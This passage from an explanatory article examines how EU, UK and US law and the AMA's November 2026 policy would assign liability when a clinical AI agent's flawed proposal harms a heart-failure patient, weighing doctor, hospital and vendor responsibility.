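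The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law still applies, so manufacturers must provide clinical evidence, monitor their products and report serious incidents. But until August 2028, a hospital that buys a potassium agent can't rely on the AI Act to require logs and oversight, so it has to ask for them in the contract. The high-risk duties probably won't apply to an agent that only books appointments, even after that.

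The high-risk duties generally don't cover a system that was on the market before the deadline, unless its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have their own, later deadline. A private hospital could therefore install an agent in 2027 and run it for years under the old rules. Yang and colleagues note that regulators still face practical questions about what counts as a material change. A new model probably would count, but it is much less clear whether adding 50,000 notes to the agent's memory would.

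Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates medical software under its medical device law. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 British and American regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI. For now, a British hospital must decide whether an agent is a medical device based on its intended purpose, using rules not written for agents.

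### One injury and three possible defendants

Suppose the potassium agent misses the comment about the damaged sample and proposes pausing spironolactone. The doctor signs, nobody restarts the drug, and two months later the patient is in an American hospital with fluid in her lungs. She could sue the doctor, the hospital and the vendor, and each would likely blame the other two.

To hold the doctor liable, the patient would have to show that his care fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and that this harmed her. Her lawyer would argue that he should have opened the laboratory report, since the comment was in the record. The doctor would reply that the agent gave him no reason to. Courts often judge doctors by what other doctors do, so hurried approval could become a defence if it became normal. He may be more likely to be found liable for failing to check on her during the two months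 after he stopped the drug.

**The hospital** is usually responsible for the negligence of the doctors it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for example in how it chose which laboratory fields the agent reads and how many proposals each doctor has to check. If a nurse had already reported the same fault and nobody acted, the case against the hospital would be much stronger.

The patient could sue the vendor, arguing that the product had a defective design or that the vendor failed to warn about damaged samples. American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product for such claims. The vendor would blame the hospital's settings and the doctor's signature. That defence would be fairly convincing if the hospital had built the agent on the vendor's platform.

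The patient also has to prove that the pause caused her illness, which is difficult because people with heart failure are often hospitalised even when they take the right drugs. She would need the agent's logs, which the hospital or the vendor holds, to show why it made the proposal. Yang and colleagues warn that it becomes hard to tell who is responsible when several organisations develop, adapt and configure a system. If three organisations were involved, each could have its own lawyers, and the patient could wait a long time for an outcome.

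If the agent had stopped the drug without a doctor's signature, the doctor would have little part in the case, and the dispute over liability would be mainly between the hospital and the vendor. National Law Review says the question of who is responsible when autonomous AI produces harmful outputs remains largely unanswered. It advises hospitals to confirm that their liability insurance covers decisions driven by algorithms, which is worth doing before the agent goes live.

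### The AMA's November policy

On 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on liability for clinical AI. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association will lobby for laws that shield doctors from liability for rejecting an AI tool's advice or not using the tool. The AMA also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The policy has no legal force unless legislators act on it.

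The AMA has good reasons for it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit each time she overrules an agent will approve things she doubts, so her review will be worth very little. Vendors are also often the only ones who can fix a fault in the model. Under earlier AMA policy, which Tyroch's resolution reprints, developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance, and an organisation that forces doctors to use AI should be liable if the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk.

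Vendors will probably object that they don't control how hospitals use their products. In the potassium case, the model may have worked as designed, but the hospital had left the crucial comment out of the data. Vendors will also ask what "defective" means for software that everyone knows will sometimes be wrong, and whether each remaining error is a defect if an agent makes half as many errors as the clinic did without it. If courts decided that it was, vendors would raise prices or avoid the sickest patients, who may have the most to gain. These are fair objections to automatic liability for every error, but they are much weaker against liability for faults that a vendor knew about and didn't disclose.

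Patients, meanwhile, may be unable to recover damages from either the vendor or the doctor. Suppose the potassium reading is real and the agent proposes an urgent repeat test, but the doctor dismisses the proposal without reading it and the patient dies. The vendor owes nothing because its product worked, and a broad version of the AMA's protection could shield the doctor as well. Earlier AMA policy would also protect doctors who rely on an AI tool when they have no reason to know of concerns about its quality. Together, these policies could protect a doctor in many cases whether he follows the agent or ignores it.

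A narrower law could protect a doctor who considers the recommendation and records a sensible reason for rejecting it, while leaving ordinary negligence rules in place for a doctor who never looked at it. Legislators could also let the patient claim full compensation from the hospital, which could then recover a share from the vendor. The patient would not have to work out whether the hospital or the vendor left out the laboratory comment, and the hospital would have a strong reason to find out because it could recover money from the vendor.
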